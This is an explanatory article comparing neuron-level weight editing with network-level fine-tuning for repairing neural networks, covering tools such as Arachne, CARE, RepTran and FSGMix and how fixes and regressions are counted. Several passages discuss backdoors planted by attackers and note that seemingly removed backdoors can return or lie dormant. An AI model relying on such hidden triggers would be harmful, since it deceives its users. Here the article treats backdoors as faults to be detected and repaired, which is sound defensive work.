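# Neuron-level and network-level repair of deep neural networks: editing a few weights compared with fine-tuning on augmented data

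## What repairing a neural network means and how side effects are counted

Repairing a neural network means changing a trained network so that it handles a given set of failing inputs correctly and keeps its other correct behaviour. The term comes from software engineering, where automated program repair tools search for patches to faulty code. Methods range from neuron-level repair, which selects a small set of weights (the learned numbers inside the network) and changes only those, to network-level repair, which trains all the weights further, usually on data enriched with the failures and altered copies of them. Both can fix mistakes but can also cause new ones on inputs the network used to handle correctly, so a comparison depends heavily on how one counts the fixes and the new mistakes.

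### Inside an image classifier

A classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes may label too many cats as dogs. Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022) chose this confusion as a repair target in *NeuRecover*.

The basic unit of such a network is the neuron, which in software is just a number. Neurons stand in layers. The first layer holds the pixel values of the photograph and the last holds one score per class, with the highest score giving the answer. In the layers between, each neuron multiplies the values from the layer before by weights, adds up the results, adds a constant of its own (the bias) and passes the total through a fixed function σ:

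$$a_i = \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j + b_i\Big)$$

One common σ replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) teaches beginners with a toy network of 13 neurons, which already has 42 weights and 10 biases. People who work on repair often say "weights" to mean both weights and biases.

Training sets these numbers. A loss function measures how far the network's scores lie from the right answers, for instance by averaging the squared differences over the training photographs. The gradient gives the slope of that loss for every weight: how fast the loss rises if the weight grows a little. Training then moves each weight a small step down its slope,

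$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where the learning rate η sets the size of the step, and repeats this many times on small random batches of photographs.

This way of building a program makes it hard to repair. A weight that contributes to misclassifying a certain cat as a dog may also help classify real dogs correctly. Tokui and colleagues quote a saying about machine learning systems, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". It is also unclear whether a network's errors come from faults at all. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that programmers introduce the faults in ordinary code, whereas a network's errors emerge from training and everyone expects some of them. They leave the question open and use the word "fault" for convenience. So calling a weight "responsible" for an error is a guess that can be checked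 only by how the network behaves after the repair.

### One formula for both families

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ArchRepair*, describe repair in two steps. Write W for all the weights of the network and D for the repair set, meaning the examples that the method may use. Then

$$W^* = \text{Locate}(W, D), \qquad \hat{W}^* = \arg\min_{W^*} J(W^*, D)$$

The first step, localisation, chooses a subset W* of the weights. The second step searches for values of those weights that minimise an objective J on the repair set, keeping all other weights fixed. J can be the ordinary training loss or a score designed for repair.

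Neuron-level repair restricts changes to a very small set of weights, W*. RepTran, a repair method for Transformers (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, *REPTRAN*, 2026), changed 472 weights in its main experiment, about 0.01% of those in the part of the network it works on. Network-level repair allows every weight to change, so W* = W. It needs no localisation step and consists of training on a chosen dataset, typically the collected failures plus augmented copies of them.

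Some repairs fall between the neuron level and the network level. Layer-level repair can change the weights of one layer, and block-level repair can change those of a group of consecutive layers. Qi and colleagues favour block-level repair, and their method changes the block's structure as well as its weights. In their own small trial, however, whole-network repair usually gained the most accuracy, though it always took the longest. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) covers 36 methods, of which 14 work on neurons, 11 on layers and 11 on the whole model.

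*PRUNE* (2025) defines repair by two goals: correct answers on the failing set and continued good performance on the remaining data. The two steps above don't secure the second goal unless D also contains inputs that the network already handles well, or J rewards leaving them alone. Arachne, the tool that Sohn and colleagues built, does both. Its objective counts how many failing inputs a candidate patch corrects and how many correct inputs it leaves intact. Keeping W* small doesn't by itself protect the correct inputs, because changing a single weight leading into the "dog" score shifts that score for every photograph that activates the neuron behind it.

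### Why the repair set cannot judge the repair

A network with enough free weights can memorise its repair set, so success on that set is weak evidence that it will handle new photographs well. This is overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones.

One method that Ishimoto and colleagues compared fine-tuned a module of an image classifier until the network got every failing image in the repair set right. In the easiest of 18 tests, this also fixed nearly all of the 21 fresh images with the same error. In the hardest, it fixed all 56 repair images but only about a quarter of 25 fresh ones. RepTran did worse in that test, at 14%. The fine-tuning method scored 100% on the repair set in both tests, so you couldn't tell from that score alone which repair was better.

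For this reason, careful studies use four separate sets of data. The training set produces the original network. The repair set provides the repair method with failures and often some correctly handled inputs. Most methods produce many candidate networks, one per round of training or search, so a validation set is used to pick the best. The test set is used only once, at the end, because picking the best candidate on it would favour whichever one happened to suit those images. With CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 photographs in ten classes, You and colleagues used 45,000 images for training and 5,000 each for validation, repair and testing.

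You et al. found that some earlier studies repaired networks using part of the test data or the validation set. This tends to make a method look better than it is, and readers can't work out by how much.

Keeping the sets apart leaves few failures to test on, because a good classifier makes few errors of any one kind. The tests in the RepTran experiments each contain between 8 and 42 target failures. With 8, a single image changes the repair rate by 12.5 percentage points.

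### Counting fixes and breaks

Every test input ends up in one of four groups, as *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) sets out: right before and after the update, wrong both times, wrong and then right (a positive flip), or right and then wrong (a negative flip, or regression). All the usual measures come from these four counts. Suppose the test set has N inputs, of which the original network got C right and F wrong, and the repair fixes P of the wrong ones and breaks R of the right ones. Then

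$$\text{repair rate} = \frac{P}{F} \qquad \text{break rate} = \frac{R}{C}$$

$$\text{negative flip rate} = \frac{R}{N} \qquad \text{net accuracy change} = \frac{P-R}{N}$$

Now let the cat-and-dog classifier get 9,000 of 10,000 test photographs right, and compare two imaginary repairs.

| | Repair A | Repair B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 8,950 | 8,550 |
| Fixed (wrong, then right) | 200 | 600 |
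| Broken (right, then wrong) | 50 | 450 |
| Wrong before and after | 800 | 400 |
| Repair rate | 20% | 60% |
| Break rate | 0.56% | 5% |
| Negative flip rate | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Accuracy after repair | 91.5% | 91.5% |

Both repairs produce a net gain of 150 correctly classified photographs, so they improve accuracy equally. However, B's repair rate is three times A's, and its break rate is nine times A's.

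The two rates are also fractions of different sets: failing inputs for the repair rate and correct inputs for the break rate. Tokui and colleagues warn that one percentage point of break rate outweighs one of repair rate, because correct inputs usually far outnumber failing ones. Here the ratio is nine to one, so B's 5% break rate cancels 45 of the 60 percentage points of its repair rate.

Which repair is better depends on how much harm a regression does. If a new error does as much harm as a fixed error did, A and B tie. If it does more, A is better, and its advantage grows with the harm. There are decent reasons to think a new error often does more harm. Tokui et al. note that in safety-critical work, engineers examine failures individually and have to explain them, and regressions force them to repeat that work even when total accuracy has gone up. You et al. give the example of doctors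 who rely on their experience of an older diagnostic model and can be led into a misdiagnosis when an updated model errs in unfamiliar places. But A leaves 800 of the original 1,000 failures in place, and if the original failures include dangerous ones, a user might reasonably accept B's regressions to fix more of them.

Customers vary in how strict they are about side effects. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) distinguishes two requirements found in practice. The looser one, which both repairs meet, is that overall accuracy must not fall. The stricter one is that no input in the class being repaired may go from correct to incorrect. Repair A meets this only if none of its 50 regressions is in that class.

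Retraining a network from scratch can break correct predictions even when no repair is attempted. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the negative flip rate, compared two copies of a large image classifier trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Both copies reached 78.3% accuracy, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. If the differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other breaks the predictions for about 5.2% of all images without improving accuracy, which is a break rate of 6.6%. That is worse than repair B, although the dataset was also harder than one with ten classes of small photographs. Retraining from scratch is therefore at a disadvantage on regressions, whatever data it uses. Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights and need not change the network as much.

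Comparing published rates requires care because their denominators differ. Sohn et al. computed both rates on the inputs given to the repair method, which is a much easier test than fresh inputs. Tokui et al. divided by all failing test inputs in their general experiments, while Ishimoto et al. counted only failures of the kind under repair. You et al. print a formula for the repair rate that divides by all N test inputs. This must be a slip, because they report rates above 20% on a set of handwritten digits where the original network got only 2.1% wrong, which is possible only if they divided by the number of failures.

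### Damage that the totals miss

Even a full count of fixes and breaks can fail to show which classes were damaged. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) studied the repair of backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a network and triggers with a special pattern in the input. In one case, a repair almost completely disabled the backdoor and raised overall accuracy on a 100-class task by 0.72 points, but the worst-hit class lost between 24 and 26 points. If a task has K equally large classes, a loss of δ points in one of them lowers overall accuracy by only δ/K. With 100 classes, a 25-point loss in one class therefore lowers overall accuracy by a quarter of a point, which small gains in other classes can easily offset. In the running example, B's 450 regressions could be spread thinly over ten classes, or they could all be in the dog class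 and affect nearly half of it.

Other losses do not show up in ordinary test accuracy. One is a loss of robustness, the ability to keep giving the right answer when the input changes slightly, through fog, sensor noise or deliberate tampering. A repair may move the border between "cat" and "dog" just enough to include the failing cats, but leave many other photographs so close to it that they are classified correctly only until someone adds noise. Fairness between groups can also suffer unnoticed. One measure defined by You and colleagues is the gap between the network's accuracy on people with some protected attribute, such as race, and its overall accuracy. A repair can widen that gap while overall accuracy rises. Their comparison of sixteen methods measures robustness and fairness alongside repair rate and negative flips, which is still unusual. Ishimoto and colleagues report only repair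 rate, break rate and running time, and acknowledge that their definition of success may miss robustness, fairness and safety.

Counts of side effects also miss damage to abilities that nobody tested. A decent test set covers most of what a model does when it sorts photographs into ten classes, but the more a model can do, the less of it any test set covers. Researchers have applied the negative flip rate to language models, and *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies it to a model that answers questions about images and then learns to decline the unanswerable ones. A refusal counts as a regression if the model used to answer that question correctly. Researchers can count such regressions only on questions for which someone recorded the earlier answer. Incomplete tests can also make a fault look gone when it is not. Song and colleagues cite two studies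 of backdoors that had seemingly vanished under the standard test. In one, the behaviour came back quickly, and in the other, it stayed dormant until the researchers reactivated it.

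## How neuron-level repair finds and changes a few weights

Arachne is a good starting point because several later tools keep its outline and replace one part. Sohn and colleagues posted a simple version in 2019 that could change only the weights leading into the final layer. They have since rewritten the method, and the steps below follow the revised paper, *Arachne* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019), which still carries its original date.

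### Scoring the weights

To repair the classifier that labels too many cats as dogs, Arachne receives some of the mislabeled cat photographs, along with photographs that the network classifies correctly, and computes two scores for every weight.

The gradient loss is the size of the slope used in training, |∂L/∂w|. It measures how much the loss on a set of photographs would change if the weight moved a little. The forward impact measures how much the weight contributes to the output at its present value. For the weight $w_{ij}$ that leads from neuron j to neuron i in the next layer, it is

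$$\text{FI}(w_{ij}) = \frac{w_{ij}\,a_j}{\sum_l w_{il}\,a_l}\cdot\frac{\partial O}{\partial a_i}$$

where O is the network's output. The fraction is the share of neuron i's input that arrives through this weight, and the derivative is the output's sensitivity to neuron i.

The two scores can differ, since a weight of zero has no forward impact but may have a steep slope. Sohn and colleagues suspect that choosing weights by slope alone does damage, because a weight with little impact needs a drastic change to flip the answer. That explanation isn't fully convincing, since a steep slope means even a small change moves the loss a lot, at least near the current value. Still, their experiments show some benefit from using both scores.

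Arachne computes each score on the failures and again on an equally large random sample of correct photographs, then combines the two results:

$$\text{combined score} = \frac{\text{score on failures}}{1 + \text{score on correct inputs}}$$

The 1 prevents division by zero. Here are five weights with invented numbers:

| Weight | Gradient loss, failures | Gradient loss, correct | Combined | Forward impact, failures | Forward impact, correct | Combined | Selected |
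|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 6.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | yes |
| w₂ | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 | yes |
| w₃ | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.80 | yes |
| w₄ | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.40 | no |
| w₅ | 9.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.45 | no |

Arachne selects the Pareto front, the set of weights that no other weight beats on both combined scores. Here w₂ beats w₄ and w₅ on both, so Arachne leaves them out. It selects w₁ and w₃, even though each is weak on one score, because no weight beats w₁ on gradient loss or w₃ on forward impact.

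Measured only on the failures, w₅ has the highest gradient loss and the highest forward impact. A selection that ignored the correctly classified photographs would therefore pick only w₅, although changing it would disturb many correct answers. The 2019 version of Arachne ignored those photographs, and Tokui and colleagues criticised it for this when they built NeuRecover. The criticism no longer applies to the revised version.

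The combined score is less useful when all the raw scores are far below 1, because the denominator stays close to 1 and the correct photographs hardly count. A weight with a gradient loss of 0.010 on failures and 0.008 on correct photographs gets a combined score of 0.0099, almost the same as if it had no effect on the correct ones.

The Pareto front determines how many weights to change, so the user doesn't choose the number. In the three image classifiers that Sohn and colleagues used for most of their tests, the front contained about 8, 12 and 14 weights on average.

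### Searching for new values

Arachne then searches for better values for those weights by differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and improves them by recombination. Each candidate is a list of new values, one per selected weight. Arachne draws each starting value from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of all weights in the same layer, so the value is typical of the layer but may not be near the weight's old value.

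In every generation, each candidate X faces a challenger. To build it, the search picks three other candidates at random and computes, for each weight,

$$v = x_1 + F\,(x_2 - x_3)$$

with F drawn between 0.5 and 1. If the three candidates have 0.30, 0.10 and −0.20 for some weight and F is 0.8, the new value is 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.54. The challenger takes this new value with a probability of 70% and otherwise keeps X's value, weight by weight, with at least one weight always changing. It replaces X if its fitness is at least as high. Arachne runs 100 candidates for up to 100 generations and stops early if the best one hasn't changed for ten.

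Fitness depends on how the patched network classifies the repair images. An image scores 1 if the network gets it right and 1/(1 + loss) if not, and

$$\text{fitness} = \sum_{\text{correct before}} \text{score} \;+\; \alpha \sum_{\text{failing before}} \text{score}$$

Partial credit for wrong answers lets the search detect progress before an answer becomes correct. Right answers get no extra credit for higher confidence, whereas in the 2019 version the search could raise its fitness by making the network more confident about images it already classified correctly.

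The number α sets how heavily fixes count relative to regressions, and its default is 10. A failing image with a loss of 1 scores 0.5, so fixing it adds 10 × 0.5 = 5 to the fitness. If a correctly classified image becomes misclassified with a loss of 1, that lowers the fitness by only 0.5. At those losses, one fix can offset up to ten regressions.

The small CIFAR-10 network's most frequent error was labelling cats as dogs. In a half of the test set that the search had not used, Arachne's patches fixed on average 71% of about 104 such errors. Cat accuracy rose by 40 percentage points, while dog accuracy fell by 37. The gain is roughly 200 cats, about twice the number the network had labelled as dogs, so the patches must also have corrected cats mistaken for other things. They seem to have made the network more likely to answer "cat" in general. With α = 1, the gain for cats shrank to about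 6 points and the loss for dogs to about 4.

The same team's fairness repair involved a similar trade-off. Their network for telling women's faces from men's misclassified 13.2% of women and 2.7% of men. After repair with α = 2, the rates were 11.5% and 5.6%. The gap narrowed from 10.5 points to 5.9, but nearly two-thirds of the narrowing came from the higher error rate on men. Sohn and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that quick rebalancing may justify some loss of overall accuracy.

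### Checking the localisation

To test the selection step separately, Sohn and colleagues damaged networks by picking one weight at random among those with an above-average gradient and adding noise to it until the predicted class changed for at least 0.1% of the test images. Then they ranked all weights by suspicion and checked where the damaged one ranked. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the damaged weight ranked above 99.45% of the others on average with both scores, above 92.4% with gradient loss alone, and above 47.3% with a random order. On CIFAR-10, gradient loss alone reached 98.8%, and on German traffic signs both methods were nearly perfect.

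These figures are less impressive than they sound. The clothing network had about 79,400 weights between its layers, so an average position in the top 0.55% is around 440th place, and Arachne changes only about 8 weights. The test also plants a single fault that the gradient is likely to reveal, whereas Sohn and colleagues expect real errors to involve several weights jointly.

On real errors, the advantage of using two scores instead of one depended on the network. Given a random tenth of all CIFAR-10 failures, Arachne fixed 10.8% of them and broke 3.1% of the correct images. (The paper's text gives 0.31% for the latter, which doesn't match its own counts.) With gradient loss alone, the rates were 13.6% and 5.9%, and the network lost a net 103 correct images instead of 14. On the other two datasets, the break rates with one score and with two differed by only 0.1 percentage points. Changing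 random weights fixed and broke little on all three datasets.

### Other ways to choose the weights

NeuRecover looks for suspects in the network's own past. Tokui and colleagues assume that an image the network once got right should be relatively easy to win back. The tool compares the finished network with a copy saved earlier in training, in their experiments one training round before the end. Images that were right then and are wrong now form the regressed data, and images that went the other way form the improved data. NeuRecover lists the weights with the largest backward impact (another name for gradient loss) and the largest forward impact on each of these two sets, and also the weights that changed most between the copies. Let $S_1$ be the weights on both lists for the regressed data, $S_2$ those on both lists for the improved data, and $D$ those that changed most. The tool selects

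$$W^* = (S_1 \cap D) \setminus S_2$$

A weight qualifies if it changed a lot and matters to the regressed data but not to the improved data. This protects recent gains, and the tool kept break rates under 2% in tests on specific failure types. But the method depends on a useful history of earlier copies of the model. You et al. had no earlier copies of their large ImageNet classifier, and on a variant of CIFAR-10, two consecutive copies differed too little for the method to find any suspect weights.

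CARE selects whole neurons and tests each one by intervention. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, fix a neuron's value at some β, run many inputs through the network while holding it there, and average a measure y of the misbehaviour:

$$\text{causal attribution of neuron } i = \mathbb{E}\,[\,y \mid do(a_i = \beta)\,]$$

The word "do" marks that the experimenter sets the value, rather than waiting for inputs that happen to produce it. For unfairness, y is the difference between the network's scores for two people who differ only in a protected feature such as gender. For a backdoor, it is the score of the class that the attacker wants. CARE takes the top 10% of neurons and adjusts their weights by particle swarm optimisation, as NeuRecover and the first Arachne also do. In this search, each candidate moves through the space of weight values with a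 velocity v, pulled towards the best position p it has found itself and the best position g found by the whole swarm:

$$v \leftarrow \omega v + r_1(p - x) + r_2(g - x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + v$$

Here r₁ and r₂ are random numbers, and ω controls how much of the old velocity carries over. The swarm minimises a weighted sum of the misbehaviour and the error rate. In a network of 139 neurons that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, CARE selected 13 neurons for repair. The repair reduced the gap between men and women in the rate of favourable predictions from 1.3 to 0.7 percentage points and lowered accuracy from 88% to 86%.

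A gradient gives the effect of changing a neuron, but only for very small changes around its current value. An intervention can reveal the effects of larger changes. Sun and colleagues prefer interventions because they regard gradients as only statistical correlation, which understates what gradients measure. To test whether the difference matters, they ran the same swarm search on neurons chosen in several ways. The table shows their results averaged over six fairness tasks and three backdoors.

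| How Sun and colleagues chose the neurons | Unfairness removed | Accuracy lost in fairness tasks | Backdoor success removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal effect (CARE) | 62% | 1.5 points | 99.5% |
| Gradient | 74% | 17.8 points | 27% |
| At random | 74% | 11.8 points | 6% |
| All neurons | 68% | 20.1 points | 36% |

Adjusting random neurons closed more of the fairness gap than adjusting the ones CARE chose, but it lowered accuracy by about 12 points. This can happen because a network that gives everyone the same answer is perfectly fair by this measure. Choosing neurons well reduced the accuracy loss in fairness repair, and backdoor repair worked only when the neurons were well chosen. Two things weaken the comparison. The swarm had the same time limit in every row and did not converge when it had to adjust all neurons, so the last row is weak evidence about ordinary training of the whole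 network. The team also measured the success of the backdoor search on test images that the search itself could use.

### RepTran's score for transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind language models and many newer image classifiers, contain feed-forward layers of the form

$$\text{FFN}(z) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 z + b_1) + b_2$$

The values after σ are the outputs of a wide middle layer, which has 3,072 neurons in the image classifier that Ishimoto and colleagues repaired. Earlier research, mostly on language models, describes these layers as a kind of memory, in which a middle neuron responds to a pattern and its outgoing weights add the associated information. RepTran therefore scores the middle neurons before the weights.

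Let Σ^cor and Σ^mis be tables of how strongly the middle neurons vary together, the covariance matrices, computed on correct and misclassified inputs. For neuron i,

$$\text{VDiff}_i = \Big|\sum_j |\Sigma^{\text{cor}}_{ij}| - \sum_j |\Sigma^{\text{mis}}_{ij}|\Big|, \qquad \text{MisAct}_i = \text{mean of } a_i \text{ on misclassified inputs}$$

$$\text{NeuronScore}_i = \text{VDiff}_i \times \text{MisAct}_i$$

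after scaling both factors to lie between 0 and 1. The product is high only if the neuron varies differently on the failures and also fires strongly on them. Each weight in W₁ and W₂ touches exactly one middle neuron. RepTran multiplies the weight's forward impact and gradient loss by that neuron's score, adds them with an adjustable balance and selects a fixed number of top weights. Differential evolution then does the rest, as in Arachne. RepTran fixed 74.7% of the target failures on average, against 17.1% for Arachne on the same kind of layer.

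The score may be noisy. The repair sets held only 14 to 56 target failures, while a covariance table for 3,072 neurons has millions of entries. With so few images, many neurons seem to vary together by chance, and because VDiff adds absolute values, these chance covariances accumulate instead of cancelling out. Some neurons would then score higher partly because they vary a lot.

RepTran also changes how the fitness function weighs fixes against regressions. It averages the scores within each set, whereas Arachne adds them up, so the same α means something quite different in each tool. With 20 failures and 2,000 correct images, averaging makes one fix count for 1/20 and one regression for 1/2,000, so even at α = 1 a fix can offset about a hundred regressions.

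### Changing the weights by gradient

The other way to find new values is to train the selected weights and freeze the rest. *Repairing misclassifications in neural networks using limited data* (Henriksen, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2022) does this with I-REPAIR, which doesn't need the original training set. According to You and colleagues, I-REPAIR uses gradients both to find weights that affect the failures more than the correct samples and to update those weights by ordinary training steps. Henriksen's team report accuracy losses up to 90% smaller than those of rival methods.

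INNER also optimises selected neurons, but finds them with tools from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks. *Interpretability Based Neural Network Repair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses a probe, typically a small model that predicts information from a network's internal values, to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the unwanted behaviour. INNER then trains the suspect neurons so that their features on failing inputs resemble those on normal inputs. Other repair methods improved when Chen and colleagues gave them the neurons INNER had selected, which suggests that the choice of neurons matters separately from how a method changes them.

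Arachne's search may have to run up to 10,000 candidate networks over the entire repair set, and it gets harder with every weight added. Sohn and colleagues chose their population size for problems with fewer than 30 weights. Gradient training can make larger coordinated changes because it computes a direction for any number of weights at once.

Those larger changes can also break more correct predictions. In the comparison by You and colleagues, I-REPAIR and INNER fixed more failures than Arachne, CARE and NeuRecover but were in the worst group for regressions. One likely reason is that the usual training loss keeps rewarding confidence after an answer has become correct, so the weights keep changing, whereas Arachne's score stops at 1 and penalizes each broken image. Another likely reason is that the search-based tools change fewer predictions, so they have fewer chances to break one.

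However, gradient training doesn't always produce larger changes. Sohn and colleagues used it on the weights that Arachne had selected, with the same emphasis on failures, and the results almost never changed. They attribute this to a rough loss surface, where small downhill steps get stuck but a search with a population of candidates can make larger jumps. Gradient training may need to change more weights than search does, or different ones.

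### What has to be true for a small edit to work

Neuron-level repair depends on the assumptions that the fault lies in a few weights, that localisation finds them, and that those weights contribute little to the network's other behaviour.

Some failures come from doubtful labels rather than faulty weights, so even perfect localisation would find nothing to correct. Sohn and colleagues repaired a network that classified tweets about airlines by sentiment, then compared the tweets it now got right with those it still got wrong. The annotators had been confident about the labels in the first group and unsure about those in the second.

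Repair also works better when the failures share a cause. Arachne fixed 83% of the cats misclassified as dogs in its repair set, but only 10.8% of a random mixture of CIFAR-10 errors. Changing a dozen weights can evidently shift the boundary between two classes but can't do much about dozens of unrelated confusions, which seriously limits its use for general repair.

A successful repair doesn't show that the fault was in the edited weights. Editing a neuron to raise the cat score can offset a weakness that arose several layers earlier. In the CARE experiments, editing randomly chosen neurons changed the networks' fairness a great deal, although nobody had located a cause. Where the fault arose may not matter to the user as long as the edited weights affect little else, so most of the case for small edits depends on that assumption.

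### Neurons with several jobs

Suppose that someone adds an amount Δ to the weight from a neuron with value a(x) to the "cat" score. For every input x, the cat score then rises by

$$\Delta \times a(x)$$

If the neuron has the value 2 on the failing cat images and their cat score must rise by one point, Δ must be 0.5. If the same neuron has the value 1.5 on images of truck radiators, the cat score of those images rises by 0.75. Any truck whose truck score was higher than its cat score by less than 0.75 is then misclassified as a cat. The number of regressions depends on how many correctly classified inputs had a margin smaller than the shift in their scores. A change deeper in the network can spread more widely, because the changed neuron feeds many others.

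Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Some researchers now dispute the long-standing view that most neurons mix unrelated concepts in this way. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that neurons are mostly understandable, and estimated that roughly 90% of those in one open language model have one main job. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

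These results are encouraging for neuron-level repair, but only to a limited extent. Cammarata counts positive and negative activations separately, so a neuron could still represent one concept when its value is above zero and another when it is below, and an edited outgoing weight multiplies both. Anthropic's finding concerns concepts that a neuron contributes at the same time, but a repair can also affect concepts that appear on different inputs, such as trucks when the repair is meant for cats. Neither result shows that a concept is represented by only one neuron. If a hundred single-concept neurons all help to recognise cats, changing five of them may have little effect.

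Even when a neuron detects only one feature, editing its weights can affect images that the repair wasn't meant to change. For example, a neuron that detects only pointed ears responds to both cats and many dogs, and the photographs that the network confuses are probably those where shared features like this one determine the answer. Strengthening the neuron's connection to "cat" would correct some misclassified cats but also cause the network to label some dogs as cats.

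## How network-level repair retrains on augmented data

Network-level repair skips the localisation step. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Few-Shot Guided Mix for DNN Repairing* that in a network with many cross-connections, the influence of a faulty weight spreads so widely that searching for it is futile. Engineers then have to choose which data to retrain on instead of which weights to edit. According to You and colleagues, these methods assume that faults come from limitations of the training data, such as a missing or rare kind of image.

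### The procedure and its loss

Suppose the classifier for cats and dogs works well on clear photographs but fails on foggy ones. Engineers collect the failures, perhaps a few hundred, and infer what they share. They make or select many more photographs of that kind and mix them with the original training data. They then train the whole network on the mixture, starting from the existing weights and usually using a small learning rate for a few epochs (passes through the data).

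Write D_o for the original data, D_a for the added data and ℓ for the loss on one example. Training then minimises

$$L(W) = (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{|D_o|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_o}\ell(x,y;W) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{|D_a|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_a}\ell(x,y;W)$$

The mixing weight λ sets how much the added data count. At λ = 0 the original training continues, and at λ = 1 the network trains only on the added images. If engineers just pool the two sets, the number of images in each determines λ. Ren and colleagues added 1,000 failures to 50,000 training images, so failures made up about 2% of the mixture. A network can do well on such a mixture and still get most of the failures wrong. Raising λ, or copying the added images several times, gives the failures more weight and the behaviour worth keeping less.

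*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) gives a rough idea of workable values for λ, although it studies robustness to adversarial attacks, not repair. Replacing some of the real images in each training batch with synthetic ones improved robustness whenever real images made up 50% to 90% of the batch, which corresponds to a λ between 0.1 and 0.5. The best value for a repair may well differ, since the images added for a repair usually cover a much narrower range.

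The learning rate η and the number of epochs together limit how far the weights can move. After T steps of plain gradient descent,

$$\|W_T - W_0\| \;\le\; \eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \|\nabla L(W_t)\|$$

where T is the number of epochs times the number of batches in each. If both settings are too low, the failures remain. If they are too high, the network may memorise the added images and lose other abilities. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, call the results extremely sensitive to such settings. They add that a failed run never proves that other settings would fail too, so engineers may have to try a lot of them. Similar networks can also respond differently. In the small trial by Qi and colleagues, training all the weights raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 85.3% to 87.4% on the largest of three related networks but lowered it from 85.2% to 84.8% on the middle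 one.

### Making images that resemble the failures

DeepRepair makes ordinary training images look like the ones the network gets wrong. It uses style transfer, which redraws one picture in the visual style of another while keeping the objects in place. According to You and colleagues, DeepRepair builds a style-transfer model from the failing samples, uses it to produce more images with the same flaws, and fine-tunes the network on them. For example, it can turn a clear photograph of a cat into a foggy one, which needs no new label. This suits failures that share an appearance, such as fog, noise or blur. It should help much less if the network fails on cats in unusual poses, because style transfer doesn't change the pose.

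Few-Shot Guided Mix (FSGMix), the method that Ren and colleagues developed, mixes standard image edits and lets the failures determine the recipe. Its menu has seven entries: stretching the contrast, rotating the image, inverting its bright pixels, and the four combinations of these. For each failing image $x^j$ with correct label $y^j$, FSGMix searches for mixing weights

$$w^j = \arg\min_{w}\; \ell\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{7} w_i\,O_i(x^j),\; y^j\Big)$$

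where $O_i(x^j)$ is the image after edit i. It then fits a Gaussian mixture model (a sum of bell-shaped distributions) to all the recipes found in this way. During fine-tuning, it draws two new recipes from that model for every training image and makes two altered copies. The loss combines the usual penalty for wrong answers with a penalty for giving different predictions on the original and its copies.

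It isn't obvious why this should work, because the search finds recipes that fix a failing image, and applying such a recipe to a clean image won't necessarily produce anything like a failure. Ren and colleagues offer only an intuition for that step, so the evidence for it is their experiment. They altered the CIFAR-10 test images with a random mixture of the same seven edits, gave 1,000 of the resulting failures to each repair method and tested on the remaining failures. The original network got all of these images wrong, so the accuracies below are repair rates.

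| How they altered the training images | Trained on failures only | Trained on failures and original data |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 13.7% | 15.4% |
| Random recipes (AugMix, an existing method) | 22.3% | 26.3% |
| Recipes learned from failures (FSGMix) | 26.9% | 27.2% |

When retraining used only the failures, learned recipes fixed 4.6 percentage points more failures than random ones. Including the original data reduced the difference to 0.9 points, so augmentation of almost any kind produced most of the repair. The network repaired with FSGMix and the original data fixed between 19% and 23% of failures from three other random mixtures.

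This test favors the repair, because the failures came from the same set of edits that the repair used. It also can't measure regressions, since it contains no images that the network got right before the repair. You and colleagues say that the evaluations of methods such as FSGMix and DeepRepair used test data improperly, and Ren and colleagues do report keeping the copy of the network with the highest test accuracy.

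### Searching for the hardest variants

Gao, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, begin with the training images and need no failures from the field. Their tool, SENSEI, looks for the version of each image that gives the network the most trouble:

$$\min_W \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\rho\in S}\; \ell\big(t(\rho,x),\,y;\,W\big)\Big]$$

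Here ρ is a list of settings, such as the angle of a rotation and the distance of a shift, and t transforms the image x according to them. The set S limits ρ to settings that leave the label valid, such as rotation angles of up to 30 degrees either way.

The loss rises and falls irregularly as an image turns or shifts, so following its slope tends to miss the worst case. One traffic-sign classifier in the SENSEI experiments got a sign right and then failed after the image was rotated by one degree. SENSEI therefore uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a small population of transformation settings for each image and creates new ones by changing a setting at random or by combining, say, the rotation from one with the shift from another. The variant with the highest loss replaces the original image in the next round of training. As the network learns, the search for harder variants continues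 from the best settings found so far. An optional shortcut skips images whose variants the network already handles well, which cut training time by a quarter on average.

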